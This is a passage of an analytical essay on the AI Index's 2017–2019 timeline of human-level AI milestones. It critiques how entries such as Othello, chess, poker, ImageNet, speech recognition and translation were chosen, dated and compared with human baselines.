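# The AI Index timeline of human-level performance milestones (2017–2018)

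## What the timeline was and what it listed

The AI Index is a yearly report on research, business activity and technical progress in artificial intelligence. A group at Stanford University published the first edition in November 2017. That edition and the next two included a short dated list of tasks on which, in the editors' judgement, AI systems had matched or surpassed human performance, or come close. The timeline starts with the board game Othello and also includes chess, Go, poker, speech transcription, translation and cancer diagnosis.

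The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife Mary Horvitz defined and endowed. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived the Index and assembled its steering committee, whose other members were Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark of OpenAI. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance, through its news service Toutiao, funded the Index.

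The committee wanted to ground talk about AI in data. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2017) wrote in *AI Index 2017 Annual Report* that without figures, people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI or made decisions about it. So they mostly published counts (papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job adverts) and benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare systems. ImageNet, for instance, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system's score is the share it labels wrongly. The human baseline is people's score on the same test, which for ImageNet is an error rate of about 5%.

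The Index uses "milestone" to mean one dated entry in the timeline. Some milestones are based on a benchmark and a human baseline, others on a match against a human player. The editors never fixed which humans count. AI is compared with the world champion in checkers, board-certified dermatologists in identifying skin cancer, and amateur teams in the video game Dota 2.

### The entries

The 2017 list had eleven entries. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) reprinted them and added four more. The committee had grown from four members to nine by then. The last three rows below come from the list's third and final printing, in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019). The years are as printed, including 1980 for Othello, although the wins in that entry date from 1989 and 1997.

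| Printed year | Task | Result given in the entry | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Othello | BILL beat the top-ranked US player 56–8 in 1989; Logistello won all six games against the world champion in 1997 | 2017 |
| 1995 | Checkers | Chinook beat the world champion | 2017 |
| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | 2017 |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!* (quiz show) | IBM's Watson beat two former winners and took the $1 million prize | 2017 |
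| 2015 | Atari games | A Google DeepMind system reached human level in most of 49 games | 2017 |
| 2016 | Object detection in ImageNet | Error rate under 3%, against about 5% for people | 2017 |
| 2016 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 2017 |
| 2017 | Skin cancer classification | A system performed comparably to 21 dermatologists | 2017 |
| 2017 | Speech recognition on Switchboard (recorded phone calls) | Microsoft and IBM came "within close range" of human parity | 2017 |
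| 2017 | Poker (two-player, no-limit Texas Hold'em) | Libratus beat four top players over 120,000 games; DeepStack beat a group of professionals | 2017 |
| 2017 | Ms. Pac-Man | Maluuba's system reached the maximum score of 999,900 | 2017 |
| 2018 | Chinese–English translation | A Microsoft system matched human quality on a set of news stories | 2018 |
| 2018 | Capture the Flag (in the video game Quake III Arena) | DeepMind's agents won more often than strong human players, in a modified version | 2018 |
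| 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beat amateur teams under restricted rules and failed against professionals | 2018 |
| 2018 | Prostate cancer grading | A Google system was 70% accurate; pathologists averaged 61% | 2018 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold (protein structure) | DeepMind's system predicted structures more accurately than before | 2019 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar (the video game StarCraft II) | DeepMind's system beat a top professional | 2019 |
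| 2019 | Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | A system was more accurate than specialists, with slightly more false alarms | 2019 |

The 2019 list was loosely edited. Its editors announced two new achievements in the introduction but listed three. They also renamed the ImageNet entry from object "detection" to object "classification", which is a different task. A classifier names the main object in a picture, while a detector also has to locate the objects.

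After that the list disappeared. The technical performance chapter of AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) has no milestones section and shows human baselines on individual charts instead. The Index still plots benchmark scores against a human baseline, as in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*.

### From "credible claims" to "reached or beat"

In 2017 the section was headed "Towards Human-Level Performance?" Shoham and colleagues began by noting that a 1970s hand calculator already beats people at arithmetic. They argued that competence is harder to judge for more general tasks, such as answering questions, playing games or diagnosing illness. They offered the list as a catalogue of "credible claims" and said that some entries described superhuman performance, while others described only significant progress towards human performance. They did not label which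 entries were which, so readers have to work that out from the wording of each.

The 2018 heading was "Human-Level Performance Milestones", without the question mark. In the introduction, Shoham and colleagues described the previous year's list as cases where AI "reached or beat human-level performance". The eleven entries had not changed in any way that justified this stronger summary. The speech entry still described Microsoft and IBM as close to human parity, and the Atari entry still named a game, Montezuma's Revenge, that was well beyond the system's ability. One of the four new entries described OpenAI Five as "not yet superhuman" because it had failed to beat a professional team. A reader who relied on the new summary would have thought AI had already reached human level in all of these. The editors gave no reason for the change, which may just have been a careless summary of the previous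 year's section.

All three printings kept one caveat, that the achievements don't show whether the systems can generalize, that is, cope with tasks other than the one they were built for. The 2017 version is the fullest. A person who can read Chinese characters, Shoham and colleagues observed, probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something of the culture and could recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant. An AI developer would need a different system for each of those, and even on its own task a system's performance "may degrade dramatically if the task is modified even slightly". By 2018 a general warning against over-interpretation had replaced the example. The same paragraph describes the listed tasks first as "general, but sophisticated", which fits awkwardly with that warning, and then as "highly specific", which describes the entries much better. The Chinese translation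 entry, for example, covers only one set of news stories.

### How entries got onto the list

None of the three editions includes a rule for choosing milestones. In 2017 the editors referred to "credible" claims and a "short list of notable areas" but gave no test for "credible" or "notable". Each technical performance chart in the 2017 report has a reference to an appendix on sources and methods, but the milestones do not. The 2018 edition has links for the milestones instead, and for all four of that year's additions, the link leads to a page by the company that built the system.

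The entries show that the timeline had no rule for inclusion. Dota 2 was listed although it was a near miss, and there must have been many other near misses that were left out. The Ms. Pac-Man entry reports the highest score the game allows and mentions no human player. The AlphaFold entry compares the system with earlier accuracy and doesn't mention people either.

The list in the 2019 chapter also omits GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, although the AI Index team reported in the same chapter that systems had passed the non-expert human score in June 2019. That result looks like as good a milestone as most of those on the list.

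Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, one of the experts whom the editors invited to comment in 2017, asked for "meta-comments about the criteria for including indices". He was referring to all of the Index's measures, but his request fits the timeline better than almost anything else in the report.

If *Jeopardy!* counts as a game, games make up eight of the eleven entries in 2017, ten of fifteen in 2018 and eleven of eighteen in 2019. Ms. Pac-Man is an Atari game, so two of the original eleven entries come from the same console. Shoham and colleagues anticipated the objection to including so many games, and replied that researchers use them often because they offer a "relatively simple, controlled, experimental environment". This is a fair explanation of why the list has so many games, but it also supports the objection, because most human work lacks the features that make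 games convenient for experiments (clear rules, an agreed score, unlimited practice).

The editors could list only what somebody had measured. Mackworth called this the "streetlight fallacy", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there: "The data that are easy to get may not be the most informative." The editors wrote that people track progress consistently where there has been progress, so their picture might be "overly optimistic". They gave several reasons for leaving areas out. Dialogue, planning and continuous robot control had no standard benchmark. Common-sense reasoning, where they put AI far below a five-year-old, had seen too little progress to measure. Others, such as recommender systems, they had not got round to. The list alone doesn't show whether a missing task is one that AI failed at, one that nobody tested or one that the editors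 ran out of time to cover. The AI Index team had still not solved this problem in 2019, when it closed the chapter by asking how to measure tasks "where we're making no progress".

The same bias makes the timeline a poor measure of how fast AI progressed. Seven of the original eleven entries date from 2015 to 2017, and all four entries added in 2018 date from that year. Progress may have sped up in those years, but the entries would cluster near the present whatever the pace, because the editors started the list in 2017 and then added the current year's news. There is also no record of the tasks that researchers attempted without success, so a success rate can't be calculated.

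Barbara Grosz of Harvard had a different complaint, that the report measured AI "in a vacuum" and left out how well it works with people and how it affects them. She praised the editors for being candid about gaps, but more benchmarks of the usual kind would not fill this one. For example, a program can parse a sentence without any idea of what the speaker wants, and the same is true in many of the settings where researchers had tested translation and question answering, but conversation requires that understanding. Grosz granted that measures involving human subjects are hard to build, but wanted the field to judge systems by their impact on people's lives.

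By that standard, the timeline is narrow for reasons that have little to do with games. The skin cancer entry compares a system with 21 dermatologists but doesn't show whether a dermatologist who uses the system does any better, which is what a patient would want to know. Grosz joined the steering committee for the 2018 edition, in which Francesca Rossi of IBM made a similar plea to move from "human vs machine" to "human+machine". The new entries still mostly compared machines with people. Capture the Flag is a partial exception, since DeepMind's agents played alongside people as well as against them.

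Horvitz was much happier with the list. He thought the section picked out "several celebrated results that are relatively easy to define and track", and he credited the editors with also discussing abilities that are hard to define, such as a toddler's common sense. He expected readers to find more blind spots and flaws in the definitions, but thought the editors were right to publish anyway because doing so put "a reasonable stake in the ground" that others could argue over and refine. This is a persuasive defence of a first attempt, but a weaker one of the later printings, in which the editors added entries and still wrote down no rule.

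Horvitz had co-founded AI100 and sat on the Index's advisory committee, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Others had a stake too. Kai-Fu Lee, who contributed an essay on China to the 2017 report, had co-written BILL, the program in the Othello entry. Sebastian Thrun, another essayist and adviser, ran the lab behind the skin cancer result. Clark's employer built OpenAI Five, and Google and Microsoft, which helped fund the Index, produced a good part of the results on the list. The editors described the Index as independent of its funders, and most of these results were famous enough that any compiler would have picked them. Still, a written criterion for choosing entries would have settled the question of favouritism in advance.

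### How Stanford and the press presented it

Stanford's own announcement was the most enthusiastic account in 2017. Stanford News said that in some ways human-level AI "has already arrived", citing chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, but it also included Shoham's remark that computers still lacked the common sense "of even a 5-year-old".

Press coverage that year mostly focused on the caveats. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) quoted Brynjolfsson on how far off general intelligence remained. The Verge's *Artificial intelligence isn’t as clever as we think* (2017) listed games that AI had "definitively conquered" and said that the computer can see everything happening in such games. That is wrong about poker, which was on the list, because the other player's cards are hidden. In Bloomberg View's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer*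 (2017), Leonid Bershidsky dismissed the systems as "one-trick ponies". He also repeated as fact that a computer had beaten people at Othello in 1980, without including the text printed beneath that date.

In its coverage of the second edition, The Verge (2018) presented the milestones as coming from fields where progress was "accelerating at surprising rates", but four additions from a single year are too few to show acceleration.

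In Axios' *AI can beat humans only one game at a time*, Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for long-term milestones that the field would set ahead of time. His model was the space race, in which engineers could name successive goals before anyone had met them: breaking the sound barrier, reaching space, reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. The AI Index's editors chose their milestones after the results were in.

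## Milestones dated by contests against people

Nine of the eighteen entries are based on a contest between an AI system and human opponents. A public match produces a date and a score that anyone can check. But the opponents range from reigning world champions to amateurs, and some of the printed years don't fit the result in the entry.

| Entry | Printed year | Opponents and format | Result | What the year marks |
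|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 1980 | World champion Takeshi Murakami, six games in 1997 | Logistello won 6–0 | No result in the entry |
| Checkers | 1995 | Don Lafferty, 32 games | Chinook won one game and drew 31 | A title defence |
| Chess | 1997 | World champion Garry Kasparov, six games | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ | First match win over a reigning champion |
| *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two games with combined scores | Watson won $77,147; Jennings $24,000; Rutter $21,600 | First win over the show's best players |
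| Go | 2016 | Lee Sedol, five games | AlphaGo won 4–1 | First match win over one of the world's best |
| Poker (Libratus) | 2017 | Four professionals, 120,000 hands in total | Libratus won | First clear win over top two-player specialists |
| Poker (DeepStack) | 2017 | Eleven professionals, about 3,000 hands each | DeepStack won | Publication; the games were in late 2016 |
| Capture the Flag | 2018 | 40 people, mixed with AI agents in two-player teams | Agents had the higher win rate | Publication |
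| Dota 2 | 2018 | Amateur teams, restricted rules | OpenAI Five won | First wins over amateur teams |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | Professional Grzegorz Komincz, five games | AlphaStar won 5–0 | Announcement; the games were in December 2018 |

### Othello

In Othello, players trap lines of the opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The timeline's 1980 label for Othello is earlier than even BILL's 1989 win over Brian Rose, the top US player.

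A tournament in June 1980 could explain the label. Six programs and two people, world champion Hiroshi Inoue of Japan and US champion Jonathan Cerf, competed in the Northwestern Man-Machine Othello Tournament. Rosenbloom (1981) noted in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that each champion lost to a program. Rosenbloom's own program, Iago, came fifth and lost to both champions. Later histories name The Moor, which David Levy helped to write, as the program that beat Inoue.

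Some of those histories, probably mistakenly, describe a six-game match in which The Moor won once. Iago's results add up to seven games, one against each of the other entrants, so Inoue presumably played six games against six different programs. When a champion played six games against a single program in 1997, Althoefer (1997) reported that it was the first such match in Othello.

So 1980 is at best the year a program first won a single game against a world champion. The editors may not have meant even that, because they mention neither Inoue nor The Moor. Their entry begins "In the 1980s", and somebody may have turned the decade into a year.

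Neither 1981 nor 1989 is a much better date. In January 1981 Iago won all eight of its games at a tournament in Santa Cruz, and Cerf, who had become world champion by then, judged the top programs there "equal (if not superior) to the best human players". But no people played at Santa Cruz, and programs didn't enter human tournaments, so his judgment was an expert's opinion rather than a contest result. In the World Othello Federation's *Interview with Jonathan Cerf* (2025), Cerf remembered losing a public game to a program and feeling that he had let other human players down. The interviewer also mentioned a 1983 match in which Cerf beat the program ODIN twice, both times leaving it with no discs on the board.

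The 1989 win was against Rose, who was the top-ranked US player but not a champion, and not necessarily close to the best in the world. Cerf believed that the best 500 players in 1979 were all Japanese, though the gap may have narrowed by 1989.

The decisive match was between Logistello and the reigning champion, Takeshi Murakami, in Princeton in August 1997. According to the *Match Rules*, each side had two hours per game, the colours alternated, and Murakami chose the clock. Logistello won all six games, the first three by 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26.

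Murakami played under easier conditions than Kasparov had against Deep Blue three months earlier. Michael Buro, who wrote Logistello, compared the two matches in *Frequently asked questions about the match*. Murakami could study hundreds of Logistello's past games, while Kasparov had almost nothing to study on Deep Blue. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, against more than 200 million for Deep Blue. Buro also pointed out that people find it harder to think ahead in Othello than in chess, because one move can change much of the board. This difficulty accounts for part of a program's lead over people in Othello.

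If Othello has to meet the timeline's standard for chess, a match win over the reigning champion, its date should be 1997 and the printed label is 17 years too early.

### Checkers

In the checkers entry, Shoham and colleagues wrote that Chinook "beat the world champion" in 1995. Chinook played a match that year, but its opponent, Don Lafferty, was not the champion.

A University of Alberta team led by Jonathan Schaeffer built the checkers program Chinook, and the university's *Competitions* lists its matches. In London in 1992, Chinook played Marion Tinsley, who had dominated checkers for four decades. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. They met again in Boston in 1994 and drew the first six games before Tinsley fell ill and withdrew, forfeiting the title to Chinook. Chinook then drew a 20-game match against Lafferty in Boston. The following year, in Petal, Mississippi, it beat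 Lafferty by one game in a 32-game match.

Chinook was therefore defending its title in the 1995 match. This man–machine title was separate from the human one because the checkers associations had argued over whether programs should be allowed to compete for the human title. In 1996 Lafferty, as US champion, challenged the defending champion, Ron King, for the human title.

The date of the milestone depends on what counts as reaching it. Chinook first won a game against Tinsley in 1992 and first held a title in 1994, but it never won a match against him. The 1995 result is decent evidence that Chinook had reached the level of the best active players, though one decisive game in 32 is a narrow margin. In 2007, Schaeffer's team made matches unnecessary by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The resulting program cannot lose.

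### Chess and Go

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in New York in May 1997 is the most clear-cut entry on the list. Kasparov was the reigning champion, the match was public, and the list gives the correct year.

Even so, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) wrongly dates the victory to 1996, the year of an earlier match in Philadelphia. Deep Blue won the first game of that match, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. If winning a single game against a champion were enough, as the Othello label might suggest, 1996 would be correct for chess.

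Deep Blue won the 1997 match by only one point, and IBM then retired the machine without a rematch, so the match did not show that computers had become reliably better than the best people. In 2002 and 2003, leading players drew three matches against commercial programs. Programs on ordinary desktop computers did not win decisively until 2005 and 2006, the second time against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. For a forecaster, 1997 is the right date for when a chess computer first won a big match, but 2006 is closer to when the best humans no longer had a real chance.

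The gap has since grown much wider. Thompson and colleagues put the best program of 2021 at 3547 Elo, while the highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, that 665-point difference gives the human an expected score of about 2%.

The date also depended on money and hardware. Deep Blue had 480 specialised processors. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have reached the milestone several years earlier, at a fraction of the cost. They estimate that AlphaGo, which plays Go, used roughly 7,500 times more computing power than Deep Blue.

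The date of AlphaGo's milestone depends on which opponent is chosen. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles but was no longer top of the rankings. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.

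Shoham and colleagues date the Ke Jie match to March 2017 in all three printings, but it took place in May. The error doesn't affect the year the entry gives for the milestone, though it would matter for a bet with a deadline in April. The entry also mentions that a still later version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the original 100–0, but a match between two programs doesn't measure performance against people.

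### Jeopardy!

Watson's opponents were stronger than the phrase "former winners" suggests. Ken Jennings had the show's longest winning streak, at 74 games, and Brad Rutter had won the most money.

The contest was less equal than a board game, however. In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue aloud, and the first player to press a buzzer afterwards gets to answer. Watson received each clue as text and could press within milliseconds of the signal to buzz. Jennings and Rutter often knew the answer but pressed too late. The final scores therefore reflect both knowing answers and pressing quickly, and a machine was certain to be good at the second. A match on equal terms might have been much closer. The sample was also small, since only two games decided the result.

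### Poker

A good poker player can lose to a bad one for a whole evening because the cards matter so much, which is why the matches in the poker entry involved so many hands. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four professionals in January 2017. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, played eleven professionals for about 3,000 hands each.

The arithmetic is simple. Poker players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets in each hand. Suppose the result of one hand typically varies by about 15 big blinds either way (its standard deviation). The uncertainty in a player's average result is then 15 divided by the square root of the number of hands:

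- After 100 hands it is 1.5 big blinds per hand.
- After 3,000 hands it is about 0.27.
- After 120,000 hands it is about 0.04.

Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, which is a large margin between experts. Luck could easily have hidden or produced that margin over 3,000 hands, but after 120,000 hands the margin was more than three times its uncertainty, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

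Both teams also reduced the effect of luck on the results. The organisers of the Libratus match dealt mirrored hands, so that when one professional held strong cards against Libratus, another professional in a separate room held the weak cards from the same deal. DeepStack's developers estimated how much luck had contributed to each hand and subtracted it. With this correction, DeepStack was ahead against all eleven players, and by a statistically significant margin against ten.

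I would put more weight on Libratus than on DeepStack for the claim that AI had overtaken the best poker players, though DeepStack's games came first. Libratus played four specialists in the two-player game, who shared $200,000 in prize money. DeepStack's developers recruited 33 professionals, but not all were specialists in this form of poker, and only eleven finished their 3,000 hands. Shoham and colleagues date DeepStack's games to February 2017, but DeepStack played them in November and December 2016. Both programs' results are limited to two-player poker; the program Pluribus extended them to six players in 2019.

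### Team games and StarCraft II

The timeline's standard for opponents dropped sharply with Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It counted OpenAI Five's win over amateurs as a milestone. By that standard, the chess milestone would be about thirty years earlier, because chess programs were already beating amateurs in tournaments in the late 1960s.

The editors' verdict of "not yet superhuman" was correct in December 2018, since OpenAI Five had lost to two professional teams that August. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The rules still limited the match to 17 playable characters instead of more than a hundred, but the win makes 2019 the year that compares best with chess in 1997. AI Index reprinted the verdict unchanged in December 2019.

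Of the contests on the list, Capture the Flag comes closest to measuring how AI compares with players in general. DeepMind compared the win rates of its agents and 40 people, rather than challenging a champion. It assigned them to randomly mixed teams, so each person played both with and against the agents. However, "strong human players" here means the strongest of those 40, in a simplified version of the game, so the result doesn't show how the agents would have done against a top professional in the full game.

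The one-line entry for StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and can see only part of the map, leaves out all the conditions. AlphaStar beat Komincz on a single map, with both sides playing the same race out of the game's three. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera. DeepMind then made a version that had to use the camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game in January 2019.

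DeepMind then tested AlphaStar under stricter conditions, limiting it to a camera view and having it play all three races. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. This was better evidence than the five games against Komincz because it came from many opponents, though a few people were still better than AlphaStar. The AI Index entry, published two months later, links to DeepMind's January announcement.

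### Repeated play

Most of the champions on this list had only a handful of games to work out how their opponent played, so they had little chance to adapt. The website computer-go.info, which lists games between people and Go programs, includes a warning that someone who keeps playing the same program can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

The Libratus match was an exception. It lasted 20 days, and the professionals compared notes every evening to look for flaws in its play. But each night Libratus computed better responses for the situations they had probed most, so they never faced a fixed opponent for long.

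A few days after the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online. The system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. But 29 teams beat it, some of them repeatedly, though few if any of those teams can have been as good as OG.

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program well above the level of any human professional. Pelrine slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A human opponent would have noticed the danger. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match, so nobody could check whether it had the same weakness when it beat Lee Sedol.

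## Milestones dated by test scores and comparisons with doctors

For most of the timeline's other nine entries, none of which involved a match against human opponents, researchers chose a test, measured how well some people did on it, and noted when a system's score passed theirs. The human score depends on who took the test, how much they practised and what counted as a mistake. A different human baseline can therefore move a milestone years earlier or later, even for the same systems.

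### ImageNet

ImageNet's classification test has 1,000 categories, and every photograph has one official label. A system makes five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. Allowing only one guess would be too harsh, because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mug. But five guesses can be too generous. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the categories include five kinds of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be sure to include the correct label.

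The timeline's human error rate of about 5% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He was one of two people tested by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, both of whom had studied the categories beforehand. Karpathy practised on 500 photographs, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second person practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Of the 204 photographs that both people labelled, they both got 2.4% wrong.

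Any of these figures could serve as the human baseline, and each gives a different date:

| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First system below it |
|---|---|---|
| Second labeller | 12.0% | 2013 (contest winner, 11.7%) |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%) |
| Either labeller right | 2.4% | 2017 (contest winner, 2.3%) |

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, announced the first system to surpass the 5.1% figure. In 2019, the AI Index team accepted 2015 as the year the first method to surpass people was published, adding in a footnote that a single person had set the baseline and didn't represent people in general. But the timeline in the same chapter still gave 2016, the year the best error rate fell below 3%.

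In 2015, a Microsoft system beat Karpathy's score by only 0.16 percentage points. His score has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 points, so his true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6%. The system's lead is well within that margin of error. By December 2015, though, another Microsoft system had reached 3.57%, which is a clear lead. So 2015 is a better date than 2016, even for a reader who requires a clear lead.

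Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machines saw better than people in general, because the system still made mistakes on everyday objects that any person would recognise. By contrast, about 37% of Karpathy's mistakes came from fine distinctions, such as those between the test's more than 120 breeds of dog. Another 24% had little to do with eyesight and came from not realising that the right category was on the list.

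Shankar and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison. Five of the researchers trained themselves on 3,000 photographs, with a 400-page guide to the categories, and then labelled 2,000 more. Each person or system made one guess per photograph, which counted as right if it matched any label the reviewers had accepted for that photograph. On the original ImageNet photographs, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, 3 to 9 points better than the systems of early 2015. The best system of 2020 scored 95.5%, too close to the best person's score to tell which was better. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was still ahead, with over 99% against 95%.

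That baseline moves the milestone to about 2020. It is no more typical of people than Karpathy's, since hardly anyone spends months learning ImageNet's categories, but it is a fairer measure of what people can do once they know the list. The researchers also tested both people and systems on newer photographs, which some of them had collected for an earlier study by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. People's scores changed by a point or less, while the systems' fell by 5 to 8 points. This is good evidence for the caveat about generalisation in all three printings of the timeline.

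Errors in the official labels are a further problem. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, put the figure at 6% or more for the validation set, the part of ImageNet with public labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled that whole set and found about 12% wrong. A third of the photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

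With labels this poor, a system can improve its score by learning the labellers' habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reported that the gains of then-recent systems were substantially smaller on freshly collected labels. Bad labels can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewers went through the remaining mistakes of a few top systems and decided that nearly half were not mistakes, although 40% were obviously wrong. An error rate of 3% may therefore be too high or too low.

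The 2019 renaming of "object detection" to "object classification" corrected an error. The timeline's low error rate and human baseline were for classification. The best detection system in the 2014 contest had an average precision of 43.9%, and Russakovsky's team had measured people only on classification.

### Atari

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the Atari result in *Nature* in 2015. Their system, DQN, learned each of 49 games from the screen image and the score. The human baseline was again one person, a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and played without sound. To compare different games, the researchers put random play at 0 and the tester at 100:

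normalised score = 100 × (system − random play) / (tester − random play)

In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was about 1,327. Its normalised score was 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points.

According to the timeline, the system reached human-level performance in "a majority of the games". That is true only because the researchers counted a score of 75 as human-level, which DQN reached in 29 games. It matched or beat the tester in 23, just under half.

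Expert players have also done better than the tester, and some have reached the maximum of 864 points in Breakout. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and colleagues compared leading systems with human world records instead and found that the systems were still far behind in most games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the original kind of human baseline in all 57 games of a longer list. So 2015 is a reasonable date for AI roughly matching a briefly trained tester in many Atari games, but AI didn't reach that level in every game until 2020.

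### Ms. Pac-Man and AlphaFold

Ms. Pac-Man was one of DQN's failures, with a normalised score of 13. Two years later, Maluuba's system got the maximum score of 999,990, which all three printings of the timeline give incorrectly as 999,900. The score can't go higher because points come in tens and the six-digit counter goes back to zero at a million.

Maluuba's researchers divided the game into more than 150 small problems. One agent might learn to reach a particular pellet and another to avoid a ghost, and a central agent chose each move by weighing their preferences. The researchers also wrote software to identify the objects on the screen, which DQN had to learn to do itself. For the record score, the system stored the sequences of moves that had completed each level and replayed them, which worked because the game started the same way every time.

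The best known human score on this version was about 266,000, so the system's score was certainly superhuman. But it relied heavily on people's analysis of this one game and on memorised routes, so it is weaker evidence than the Atari entry that machines could learn such games on their own.

The timeline's entry for AlphaFold has no human baseline. DeepMind's system came first in a 2018 contest in which research groups predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. The contest scored predictions against the laboratory structures, and most other entrants also used software. AlphaFold was a major scientific advance, but "human-level" has no clear meaning for a task that people can't do unaided.

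### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached 5.9% on Switchboard, the same as the professional transcribers it had hired, and claimed human parity. IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017 but did not claim parity. In the human baseline IBM had commissioned, the best of three transcribers had an error rate of 5.1% after a quality check. Microsoft's system matched that figure in August 2017.

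Shoham and colleagues noted in an appendix that reported human error rates included 5.9%, 5.1% and even lower figures, and they chose 5.1%. On that baseline, Microsoft had reached parity three months before the report came out, so "within close range" was slightly too cautious. The milestone was reached in 2016 on Microsoft's original baseline, but had not yet been reached on the lowest estimates. In later printings, the entry links to a Microsoft announcement from September 2016, when the company's error rate was 6.3%.

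The two companies' estimates of human error differed far more on CallHome, a companion set of calls mostly between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3% of the words wrong, and IBM's got 6.8% wrong. IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, which was better than Microsoft's transcribers but much worse than IBM's own.

Even the Switchboard figure comes from a small test set that researchers had used since 2000. Shoham's team mentioned a concern that systems had become too closely fitted to it. If so, the same error rate would not hold in a noisy meeting or with an unfamiliar accent.

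### Chinese–English translation

A sentence can have many correct translations, so instead of counting errors, Microsoft's researchers asked bilingual crowd workers to rate translations from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings for the system and for human translators. In March 2018 they reported that their system had reached parity on about 2,000 news sentences.

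Under this definition, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. Raters who are careless, or who see too little text to notice mistakes, give good and bad translations similar ratings. Two groups re-examined Microsoft's translations in August 2018 and found that this had probably happened.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the system's translations with human ones. When the translators judged isolated sentences for accuracy, they had no significant preference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the system's 37%. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as translating the same company's name in two different ways.

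Antonio Toral and colleagues found a second flaw. Half of the "Chinese" articles had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier to translate back. On articles originally written in Chinese, human translators did better than the machine. The team also found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

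The evidence is strong enough to reject 2018 as the date when machines matched professional translators, even for news. It does support the narrower claim that crowd workers could not tell the difference between machine and professional translations sentence by sentence. Both critiques came out more than three months before the AI Index first listed the result. The entry doesn't mention them, and the editors reprinted it unchanged in 2019.

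### Comparisons with doctors

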